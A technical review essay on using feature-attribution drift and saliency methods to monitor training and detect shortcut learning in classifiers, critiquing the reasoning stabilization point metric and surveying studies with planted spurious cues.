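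### Explanation drift

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, defines explanation drift for text classifiers during fine-tuning, in which engineers continue to train an existing language model on a specific task. The model reads a text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each epoch $t$, the method computes a gradient times input score $E_t(x)_j$ for every token $j$ of every text $x$ in a fixed probe set $P$. It then takes absolute values and divides by their sum, so that the scores for each text add up to 1:

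$$\tilde{E}_t(x)_j = \frac{|E_t(x)_j|}{\sum_k |E_t(x)_k| + \varepsilon}$$

(The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.) The drift for one text is one minus the rank correlation between this epoch's scores and the last epoch's, and the explanation drift $D_t$ is the average over the probe set:

$$d_t(x) = 1 - \rho\big(\tilde{E}_t(x), \tilde{E}_{t-1}(x)\big), \qquad D_t = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} d_t(x)$$

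Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the tokens have the same order of importance at both epochs, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Take a film review that reads "a dull but charming film", with these made-up scores:

| Token | Score, epoch 1 | Share (rank) | Score, epoch 2 | Share (rank) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.02 | 2% (5) | 0.03 | 3% (5) |
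| dull | −0.30 | 30% (2) | −0.12 | 13% (3) |
| but | 0.10 | 10% (3) | 0.24 | 27% (2) |
| charming | 0.50 | 50% (1) | 0.45 | 50% (1) |
| film | 0.08 | 8% (4) | 0.06 | 7% (4) |

Only "dull" and "but" swap ranks. For $n$ tokens with no tied ranks, the rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - 6S/(n(n^2-1))$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared changes in rank. Here $S = 2$ and $n = 5$, so the correlation is 0.9 and the drift is 0.1.

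Because drift is based on ranks, it would be zero if "charming" rose from 50% to 90% and the other tokens shrank in proportion. Cosine similarity, which Dhayalkar mentions as an alternative, would detect this change. Using absolute values also hides a word's switch from supporting the label to opposing it if the size of its score stays the same.

A single token also has little influence on the drift of a long text. If one of $n$ tokens jumps from least to most important and the others keep their order, the drift is $6/(n+1)$, or about 0.15 for 40 tokens. A new shortcut might cause such a jump, but some reshuffling among the many unimportant tokens could easily produce a larger drift.

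### A stabilization point in the middle of the run

Dhayalkar reduces the drift curve to a single epoch, the reasoning stabilization point (RSP). This is the first epoch at which the average drift over a window of $w$ epochs is no higher than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{RSP} = \min\Big\{ t : \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} D_{t+k} \le \tau \Big\}, \qquad \tau = \text{median}(D_2, \dots, D_T)$$

The drifts start at $D_2$ because the first epoch has no predecessor. Taking the threshold from the run itself avoids tuning it on outside data.

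Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on each of two tasks for five epochs with three random seeds. The SST-2 task is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The probe set was 500 validation examples, and the window was two. The RSP was epoch 3 in every run. Peak accuracy was at most one percentage point higher than accuracy at that epoch, and Dhayalkar concludes that the attributions become stable early.

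But epoch 3 is what the formula gives for any drift curve that falls steadily over five epochs. Suppose that the four drifts are 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.10. The median of four numbers is the mean of the middle two, so

$$\tau = \frac{0.20 + 0.12}{2} = 0.16.$$

The window starting at epoch 2 averages $(0.40 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30$, which is above the threshold. The window starting at epoch 3 averages $(0.20 + 0.12)/2 = 0.16$, which equals the threshold and so passes. The same will happen with any falling drifts, because the second window contains the two drifts that determine the median.

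The curve does not have to fall steadily. If $D_2$ is the largest drift, the median is the mean of the two larger drifts among the other three, and no pair from those three can have a higher average. Epoch 3 therefore always passes. Epoch 2 can pass only if $D_2 + D_3 \le D_4 + D_5$, which requires the drift to dip in epoch 3 and then recover. Since a classifier's attributions usually change most at the start of fine-tuning, a result of 3.0 in every setting was close to guaranteed.

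In a longer run with falling drift, the same rule gives the midpoint, such as epoch 6 of 11 or epoch 11 of 21. The size of the drift doesn't affect the result, because doubling all four drifts in the example also doubles the threshold. A network whose explanations are still changing a lot therefore gets the same stabilization point as one whose explanations have settled. The result also depends on whether every drift in the window must be below the threshold or only their average. Dhayalkar describes the RSP as the epoch after which drift "remains below a threshold" for the whole window. If every drift had to be below it, a falling curve over five epochs would always give epoch 4.

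The RSP also can't be computed during training, because its threshold is the median over the whole run. An engineer could instead set a fixed threshold from earlier runs, which would give a usable signal during training and make the result depend on the size of the drift. Dhayalkar did not test this version.

### A planted token

In a second experiment, Dhayalkar planted a shortcut by adding a made-up token to the start of 80% of the training examples before fine-tuning, with a different token for each of the two labels. The validation examples had no added tokens. The table gives the mean accuracy, in percent, at epoch 3 and at the best epoch.

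| Model and task | Ordinary training: epoch 3 / best | Planted tokens: epoch 3 / best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 90.21 / 91.21 | 88.03 / 89.87 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.08 / 88.91 | 83.51 / 84.56 |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 91.40 / 92.09 | 89.68 / 90.63 |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.16 / 91.39 | 88.55 / 88.82 |

The stabilization point was epoch 3 in all of these runs too, so it does not distinguish a model with a shortcut from one without. The drift curve was unlikely to reflect the tokens, because none of the 500 probe texts contained one. At most it could show side effects, such as a change in how the model ranks ordinary words.

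What did reveal the shortcut was a separate measurement, the share of attribution on the planted token. Dhayalkar took 200 training examples with the token and averaged its normalised score:

$$M_t = \frac{1}{|P_s|} \sum_{x \in P_s} \tilde{E}_t(x)_{s(x)}$$

Here $P_s$ is the set of 200 examples and $s(x)$ is the position of the token in text $x$. In the plotted runs, one for each model and task, this share grew and peaked near epoch 3. An engineer who stopped training at the stabilization point, as the paper suggests, might keep one of the checkpoints with the most attribution on the shortcut. However, the runs lasted only five epochs, so most of the epochs at which the share could have peaked are near epoch 3.

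Dhayalkar describes the validation accuracy as competitive despite the shortcut. The best accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than in ordinary training, but someone with only the contaminated run would have nothing to compare it with, and a real validation set would usually contain the cue too.

A model that used only the tokens would have scored about 50% on the clean validation examples. These models scored 84% to 91%, so they had also learned to use the text, presumably because 20% of the training examples had no token. Dhayalkar did not test what the models do when the token and the text disagree, so the share $M_t$ shows that the token received attribution but not how much the models relied on it.

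Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, ran this kind of test with a different planted cue. Their task was MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They put an unusual quotation mark at the start of the second sentence in 10% of the training examples labelled "follows". DistilBERT trained on this data scored 81.96% on the ordinary validation set, compared with 82.37% when trained without the planted mark. When they added the mark to every example in a harder test set, the model answered "follows" every time, getting 100% of the examples with that label right and 0% of the others. This result is relevant to Dhayalkar's accuracy table because a model can classify clean texts accurately and still ignore the text when the cue is present.

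Some evidence from images suggests that the share of attribution falling on a known cue tracks how much a network relies on that cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 17 networks were each trained with a patch on a different percentage of the dog images, from 0% to 100%. As the percentage rose, the networks misclassified more ships that had the patch and more dogs that lacked it, and a growing share of the attribution fell on the patch. The experiment compared finished networks, so it does not show that the share would follow reliance from one checkpoint to the next. Gradient-based attribution scores can also change a great deal while the predictions stay the same, as *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) notes.

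### Stable reasons need not be good reasons

Dhayalkar suggests that continued drift after the stabilization point could mean that the model is turning to brittle cues, while also warning against using drift alone as a criterion for robustness. Du and colleagues interpret stability in nearly the opposite way. Because models tend to pick up shortcuts first, they reason, an example whose attributions hardly change between the first epoch and the end of training is probably one that the model solves with a shortcut. They give each training example the score

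$$v_i = \cos\big(g_1(x_i),\, g(x_i)\big),$$

where $g_1(x_i)$ and $g(x_i)$ are the integrated gradients of its words after the first epoch and at the end. If the predicted label changed in between, the score is 0.

To test the score, they fine-tuned BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, with a penalty on confident predictions for high-scoring examples. They measured accuracy on a hard subset of MNLI and on HANS, a set of artificial sentences where counting shared words gives the wrong answer:

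| Examples penalised | Hard subset (%) | HANS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.38 | 52.17 |
| Those with stable attributions | 76.51 | 56.39 |
| Random ones | 73.66 | 55.28 |

The last row uses scores that the researchers shuffled between examples. On HANS, these shuffled scores still produced about three quarters of the improvement, so most of that gain did not come from finding the right examples. On the hard subset, penalising stable examples raised accuracy by 1.1 points, while penalising random ones lowered it by 1.7. This gives some evidence that stable attributions and shortcuts are associated, and better evidence than HANS does, but the effect is small.

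An example with stable attributions is not necessarily suspect. A model may rely on the word "terrible" from the first epoch to the last, and the word may be good evidence for its answer. An X-ray classifier's attributions can be equally stable whether it relies on the lungs or on the tag.

Large changes are just as ambiguous. In *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) describe a case where the changes seem to be a good sign. Qi trained a small convolutional network to predict the rank of an elliptic curve, a type of equation. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational solutions, and one of rank 1 has infinitely many. For each curve, the network received 1,229 numbers, one per prime, derived from counting solutions modulo that prime. After the first epoch, the gradients with respect to these inputs looked like noise. By epoch 4 they formed a smooth pattern, and by epoch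 7 they were concentrated on the small primes, where the averages for the two ranks are known to differ most. The network classified 99.88% of held-out curves correctly.

This dataset had no planted spurious feature, and the drift reflected the network finding the signal. Qi could recognise this only because mathematicians already knew where the signal was, and Qi notes that the network did not discover the pattern independently.

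In adversarial training, by contrast, a large change in attributions accompanies a decline in robustness. This type of training uses images altered slightly to fool the network. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied why the resulting networks often become less robust if training goes on too long. They used attributions to features in the last hidden layer, where the contribution of feature $j$ to class $i$ is its activation times its weight for that class. For each pair of classes, they computed the cosine similarity between the average contributions, and they added up the positive values. A high total means that different classes share features, as cars and trucks might share wheels.

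On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at epoch 108, the most robust checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training at epoch 200. Accuracy on altered images rose from 36.9% to 47.8%, then fell to 42.5%. Wei and colleagues explain that a feature shared by two classes also raises the score of the wrong class, so a network can reduce its training loss by dropping such features even though they help on new images. These experiments had no spurious cue, and the features that faded were useful ones.

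Their result also suggests that comparing neighbouring epochs can miss slow changes. The decline took 92 epochs, so each step may have been too small to stand out in a drift curve. Comparing every checkpoint with a fixed reference, as Du and colleagues do with the first epoch, would make such a decline easier to see.

In *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks* (2023), Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues tested two simpler summaries of the attributions on ordinary image datasets without a planted cue. They measured the attributions' overall size and their entropy, which is high when the attributions are spread over many pixels. The attributions came from Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the input. The trends in size and entropy did not depend on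 how well the network generalised, and the Grad-CAM values were too volatile to give significant results.

### Following a language model's mistakes

With a large language model, an engineer can ask the narrower question of why the model preferred a wrong token to a better one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use LRP to divide the difference between the two tokens' scores among the tokens of the prompt. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and a small model wrote a comma where " and" would have been correct. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, which it clearly did in a larger model but not in the small one.

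Tan and colleagues applied this method to checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They collected instructions the model failed to follow at step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learned from example answers. They then examined the same failures at later checkpoints from fine-tuning, preference training and a final stage of reinforcement learning. The attributions changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and shifted clearly again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Over time, the prompt and the model's own earlier words gave less support to the wrong token, which they interpret as growing attention to the task.

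The choice of examples probably exaggerates the early shift. The model got every example wrong at step 1,000, so almost any other checkpoint would do better on them, even if it were no better overall. Repeating the analysis with failures from a later checkpoint would show how much of the shift comes from this selection. The study also had no known spurious feature. The attributions changed at the same time as the difference between the two tokens' scores, which is unsurprising because LRP divides up that difference. They therefore gave no earlier warning than the scores did.

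In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of this kind need to do more than compare two explanations side by side. A difference between checkpoints may be unrelated to the behaviour of interest, or may be one that any further training would have produced. They ask for fixed probes, tests that intervene on the suspected cause, and placebo controls, which are comparison runs without the ingredient under study.

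Dhayalkar's experiment could have included a control, a second set of runs that adds the same two tokens to 80% of the training examples, but at random with respect to the label. The tokens would be just as unusual and in the same position, but they wouldn't help predict the label. Position alone can attract attribution. Tan and colleagues, for example, leave out the special token that marks the beginning of a text because it often gets a disproportionately high score. If the useless tokens received 10% of the attribution and the useful ones 40%, the difference would be a much better measure of the shortcut than the 40%. The control requires more training, which is trivial for DistilBERT but usually impractical for a large model.

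### Known cues with a check on behaviour

The most convincing work on attribution shares comes from video games, where researchers can easily change the input and see what happens. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, 2019) tracked how much relevance a network assigned to the objects in Breakout as it learned to play the Atari game, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) extended this approach to four learning algorithms and added tests of behaviour. They labelled the objects in a fixed set of 50 frames, computed LRP scores for every checkpoint, and added up the scores of each object's pixels.

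At first, attribution shifted away from the bricks and the score display and towards the ball and the paddle with all four algorithms, before the game scores noticeably improved. Later, the bricks received about 60% of the attribution in networks trained with DQN and QR-DQN, but about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached scores of around 400, so the game score did not reveal the difference.

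A high share on the bricks may be legitimate, since the point of the game is to hit them. Beylier and colleagues therefore changed the colour of the bricks, which doesn't affect the rules. They tested ten networks per algorithm after every million training steps and measured the relative change in reward, where −1 means a complete collapse. The change came close to −1 during training for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed around 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on any of the four. The attribution share identified the right object to test, but only the recolouring showed that the DQN and QR-DQN networks depended on its colour.

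They also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. Most of the trained networks' attribution went to the rewarded ball, but some went to the unrewarded one. When a network could reach only one ball, it still sometimes went for the unrewarded one, so the attribution share again matched the behaviour. Other attribution methods gave the same patterns. The approach needs a list of objects in advance, and the experiments did not measure how long before a drop in reward the attribution share could have revealed the problem.

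In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* (2022), Penzel, Reimers and colleagues tested a list of features directly instead of using attributions. They trained two networks to tell melanomas from harmless moles on more than 33,000 images. One started from random parameters and the other from a network already trained to classify everyday photographs. After every batch, they checked whether the predictions still varied with a feature among images with the same diagnosis. For instance, if a network gives older melanoma patients higher scores than younger ones, its predictions contain information about age beyond what the diagnosis explains. That does not prove that age affects the output, because older patients' moles may differ in other ways, and Penzel and colleagues make no causal claim.

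Four of the twelve features were known sources of bias: age, sex, skin colour, and coloured patches that appear in some of the photographs. Both networks came to use all four, especially in the last part of training. Spurious features therefore do not always come first, and a monitor that ran only during the first epoch could have missed this. Testing so often was slow, however. One training step took about 0.24 seconds and one statistical test about 2 seconds. With three tests for each of the twelve features, testing took about 72 seconds per step, 300 times as long as the training itself.

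The list also included a few features that were supposed to be useless, such as the image's ID number in the archive, but both networks used the information in the ID. Penzel and colleagues think this is because the archive numbers its images consecutively, so the ID shows which collection an image came from, much like a hospital tag on an X-ray.

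## Detecting a shortcut that nobody has named in advance

Beylier and colleagues could recolour the bricks because they had a list of the objects in the game. Similarly, an engineer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can pick X-rays that have the tag, check that area of the heatmaps, then remove the tag and see whether the diagnosis changes. Finding a shortcut without a prior suspicion is much harder because the probe set may not contain the cue, most heatmaps are bright in several places, and the engineer doesn't know which bright place indicates a fault. Success at confirming reliance on a suspected cue is therefore weak evidence that a method can discover an unsuspected one.

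### Networks with a planted fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues compared detecting known and unknown spurious features in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, showed that attributions can reveal a spurious feature, but it assumed the user already knew about the feature.

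For the later study, they trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and tell ten dog breeds apart. In the training images of one class, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then checked that the network had come to depend on the cue, using a spurious score:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{answer is class } j \text{ with the cue} \mid \text{answer is not } j \text{ without it})$$

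Here $j$ is the class with the planted cue. If adding a tag to 100 hand X-rays changes the network's answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one cue, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

They tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on their way back through the network). To compare heatmaps they used an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They computed three measures:

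- **Known signal:** how closely the spurious network's heatmap for an image with the cue matches an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** how closely the two networks' heatmaps match on images without the cue. A high value is bad, because someone who has only such images would notice nothing odd about the spurious network.
- **False alarm:** how closely the two networks' heatmaps match on images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal network then looks as if it used the cue too. A variant compares the normal network's heatmap with the ideal map directly.

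These are the averages for the hand X-rays:

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
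| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlight the tag reasonably well when the network relies on it, but they also highlight it when the network doesn't. With the plain gradient, the match to the ideal map is 0.65 for the spurious network and 0.56 for the normal one. On the dog photographs, the normal network has the higher score, 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the spurious one. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore poor evidence by itself that the network relies on the tag. For the blur, none of the four methods came close to the ideal map, although the networks depended on the blur as heavily as on the tag.

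The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged images do not reveal reliance on the tag. Guided backpropagation's score of 0.75 fits that conclusion. But the other three methods score 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the heatmaps from those methods differed between the two networks. The difference may not mean much, since two normal networks with different random seeds would also produce somewhat different heatmaps. An engineer with only one network also can't make this comparison.

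The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. One of them, TCAV, measures how strongly a class score responds to a chosen concept direction. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, missed the blur, and raised no false alarms for normal networks. But when they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal networks, so someone who tests only sensible concepts would not find the tag.

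Rankings of influential training examples also depended on the choice of input. For an X-ray with a tag, a spurious network's top-ranked training images tended to have tags too, and the same was true of the stripes and the blur. But somebody has to choose an X-ray with the cue and notice the pattern. A common quality check for these rankings counts how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. Spurious networks scored better on this check than normal ones, presumably because all the tagged training images belonged to one class.

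### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

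| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the spurious network. People who saw only predictions rated it 4, and people who saw an explanation rated it 3, the middle of the scale. Those who saw heatmaps or concept scores also rated it lower than the normal network. But a middle rating seems unlikely to make a hospital cancel a deployment. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rated the spurious network below the middle.

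The heatmap result is the most discouraging for checkpoint monitoring. Even people who knew there might be a spurious feature, and had heatmaps to look for it, gave the network a 3. But about a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, and none could run experiments on the network. A specialist who knows the data well might do better.

### Information that people miss

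Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which tests whether the explanations contain information about the shortcut that people fail to see. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier, which receives one explanation and guesses whether it came from a spurious network or a clean one.

For each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks to recognise computer-generated shapes. The judge learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

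| Explanation | dSprites dataset: square / stripe / noise (%) | 3dshapes dataset: square / stripe / noise (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 80 / 83 / 72 | 100 / 100 / 99 |
| Influential training examples | 89 / 88 / 80 | 68 / 87 / 70 |
| Extracted concepts | 72 / 71 / 74 | 60 / 72 / 57 |

The judge was right 71 to 89% of the time on dSprites and 57 to 100% on 3dshapes. It was often right even on images that lacked the cue and did not belong to the class associated with it. For those images, its accuracy with heatmaps was 59 to 69% on dSprites and at least 98% on 3dshapes, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign of the shortcut in the 3dshapes heatmaps.

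They also criticise the similarity measures, because their artificial heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1.000 for perfect heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity near zero for two images of random noise, so the two groups presumably scaled their heatmaps differently. The judge's accuracy is easier to interpret, because 50% always means it found nothing useful.

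The reply shows that explanations can contain information that people miss, but not that anyone can use it to find an unknown cue. The researchers trained and tested a separate judge for each cue, so the judge for the square was trained on explanations from 70 networks that relied on the square. Training a judge on squares and stripes and testing it on noise would have been closer to the real problem. The judge may also have detected a side effect of the two training procedures, such as a different amount of speckle in the heatmaps. Near-perfect accuracy on images unrelated to the cue makes this more plausible.

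This level of accuracy would also produce many false alarms, because most training runs are presumably not this badly flawed. Suppose 5 runs in 100 have a serious shortcut, and a judge is right about 80% of the faulty runs and 80% of the sound ones. The judge will flag 4 of the 5 faulty runs and 19 of the 95 sound ones, so only 4 of the 23 warnings will be correct. Combining the verdicts on many heatmaps from each network could improve this, because the accuracies in the table are for single explanations.

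### What could serve as a reference for checkpoints

The judge needs many networks whose faults are already known, but a training run provides one network at successive stages, and nobody knows which stages are faulty. A summary of one run may also reveal little. For example, Dhayalkar's stabilization point was the same with and without planted tokens.

Earlier checkpoints from the same run require no extra training, but they make a poor reference. A network at epoch 2 differs from itself at epoch 20 in almost every way, so a judge trained on them would learn to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. If the network learns to use the tag in the first epoch, there may be no clean checkpoint.

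An engineer could instead train small networks with and without planted cues, save them at the same steps as the real run, and train a judge for each stage. This handles the differences between early and late checkpoints. It would work only if a judge trained on planted cues can recognise a different kind of cue, which Cardozo and colleagues did not test. Their design would also require 200 more training runs per cue.

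A less demanding option is to train a few comparison networks on data from a different source, such as a single hospital, and compare them with the main network step by step. The engineer has to guess that mixing hospitals might be a problem but doesn't have to think of the tag. The engineer needs at least two networks of each kind to tell a real difference from ordinary variation between random seeds.

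Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, use reference models to audit trained networks. Their method, OSCAR, requires labels for a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, but users don't need to know where in the image the network detects it. They train a baseline network on data where the attribute is balanced across the classes, and another network to predict the attribute. For each network, they rank image regions by attribution. If the audited network's ranking resembles the attribute predictor's beyond what the baseline explains, the audited network is probably using the attribute.

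In one experiment, a network learned to detect fluid around the lungs from 10,000 chest X-rays, of which only 50 were exceptions to the link between the diagnosis and the patient's sex. The correlation between the rankings was at least 0.90 for a ResNet-50 and fell towards zero as the researchers added more exceptions. They got similar results with photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender was the suspected attribute.

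To test whether the regions mattered, Achara and colleagues weakened the network's use of the suspicious regions and strengthened its use of the regions the baseline relied on. For the faces, accuracy in the worst of the four groups rose from 21% to 75% with a ResNet-50, while shuffled maps left it at 21% on average. For the X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% with one architecture and fell from 35% to 33% with another. The test therefore supports the face map much better than the X-ray map. In both cases, measuring each group's accuracy with the same attribute labels had already revealed the problem, and OSCAR added its location in the image.

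### Starting from a list of parts

An engineer who doesn't suspect a particular attribute may still be able to list what the images contain. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use a segmentation model to find named parts, such as eyes or hooves, and average the attribution on each part over many images. This produces one ranking of parts instead of hundreds of heatmaps, and it works even when a cue's position varies between images. An older method by Lapuschkin and colleagues, which groups similar heatmaps, would probably put a watermark in the top left and one in the bottom right into different groups.

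Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra images. When at least 15% of the zebra images had a watermark, it ranked among the most influential image parts. Accuracy hardly changed until the share passed 25%. At 25%, accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by 3.6 percentage points, and this gap eventually reached 50 points as more of the training images were watermarked.

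This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can reveal a shortcut before accuracy does. However, the researchers put "watermark" on the list themselves, in place of "neck". The comparison also favours the explanation, because accuracy changes only when the model switches its prediction between horse and zebra. If a watermark raises the probability of "zebra" from 0.6 to 0.8, accuracy stays the same. Measuring the change in probability when a watermark appears might have revealed the shortcut at 15% too.

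The researchers came closer to discovering an unnamed shortcut with photographs of actions such as climbing and fishing. Most climbers in the training data were on rock walls. The researchers compared a network trained on these photographs with one also trained on photographs of people in other surroundings. Rock, water and sea generally received less attribution in the second network, and the person received more. They did not edit the backgrounds to test whether the networks relied on them. The segmentation model can also choose the parts without a list, but it can't name a part that it doesn't detect. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried automatic segmentation on images with planted cues. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

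### Starting from mistakes

If the data contain some exceptions, the network's mistakes are a good place to look for a shortcut. The method in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* starts from one test image, such as a ship with a patch that the network takes for a dog, and looks for the parts of the training images that are responsible. It first compares the gradients of the loss for the test image and for a training image, with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$:

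$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(\text{test}),\ \nabla_\theta L(\text{train})\big)$$

If $S$ is large, a step that reduces the loss on the training image also tends to reduce it on the test image. The method then makes a heatmap of the training image by computing how $S$ changes with each pixel. For the ship, the heatmap should highlight the patches on the training images of dogs. The user has to supply the ship but does not have to name the patch. The researchers tested their heatmaps by masking parts of the training images and retraining, which is a strong check but takes a lot of compute to repeat for each checkpoint.

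*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), by Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, also starts from mistakes. Their method needs class labels but no labels for the cue. For each class, it breaks the activations down into about ten recurring patterns, or concepts. It then nudges the activations of each misclassified image in the direction that reduces the loss and records which concepts switch on or off.

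Suppose a network recognises waterbirds partly by the sea behind them. A waterbird on land already has the beak and feet of a waterbird, so the nudge towards the right answer mostly adds sea. For a landbird that the network mistook for a waterbird, the nudge removes sea. The score of concept $k$ is the average of the two effects:

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_k^{\text{missed}} + E_k^{\text{mistaken}}\right)$$

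If the nudge adds sea to 70% of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 60% of the mistaken landbirds, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag scores above 0.55, a threshold they chose by comparing scores with the actual backgrounds. The reasoning assumes that misclassified birds have their normal features in view, but if a waterbird is half hidden by reeds, the nudge might add a beak.

Suppressing the flagged concepts raised accuracy in the worst group from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. The network therefore did rely on the concepts the method found. The method did less well at identifying gender in photographs of faces. The flagged concepts seemed to capture hair length and shape, possibly because no small patch of a face contains everything that indicates gender.

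### Starting from what is normal for a class

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for concepts that influence a class strongly but rarely appear with it. They train a model related to the sparse autoencoder to imitate the computation of several layers at once, and use its weights to estimate how strongly one concept affects another. They then count how often the concepts occur together in ordinary images of the class. In one image network, this procedure flagged graffiti for the freight car class and bird feeders for the hummingbird class.

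Nobody had to name these cues, but the method needs a collection of images where the cue is as rare as it is in the real world. In X-rays from the original hospitals, 95% of diseased patients have a tag. If the method used those X-rays, the tag would look like a normal part of the disease, and the method would class it as a genuine cue.

The evidence for discovery comes only from these two classes, where the findings agree with an earlier study. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues removed background concepts from a bird classifier and raised its accuracy on images of waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%. But they found those concepts by comparing images with water and land backgrounds, so they already knew what the shortcut was.

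### Proposing cues without looking inside the network

The most complete attempt at discovery is for text, and it barely uses explanations of the network at all. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ask a language model to read training examples without their labels and propose superficial patterns. It has to write each pattern as a short rule that a computer can run, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". The procedure then has three steps:

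1. Run every rule on the data, and keep those that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
2. Find examples where the pattern is present but the label is a different one, and check whether the classifier still predicts the associated label unusually often.
3. Have a language model rewrite examples so that the pattern disappears but the meaning stays the same, and measure how much the probability of the associated label falls.

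On MNLI, the sentence-pair task that Du and colleagues used, the statistics produced ten patterns. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model relied on it. On film reviews, 13 of the patterns from the statistics were common enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words like "terrible" are legitimate evidence of a negative review.

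MNLI is an easy test of discovery because researchers have written about its spurious features for years, and the language model's training data may include their papers. The method also can't find cues that can't be stated as rules, such as a writing style. Of 100 edits checked, 6 failed to preserve the correct label. An edit often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern.

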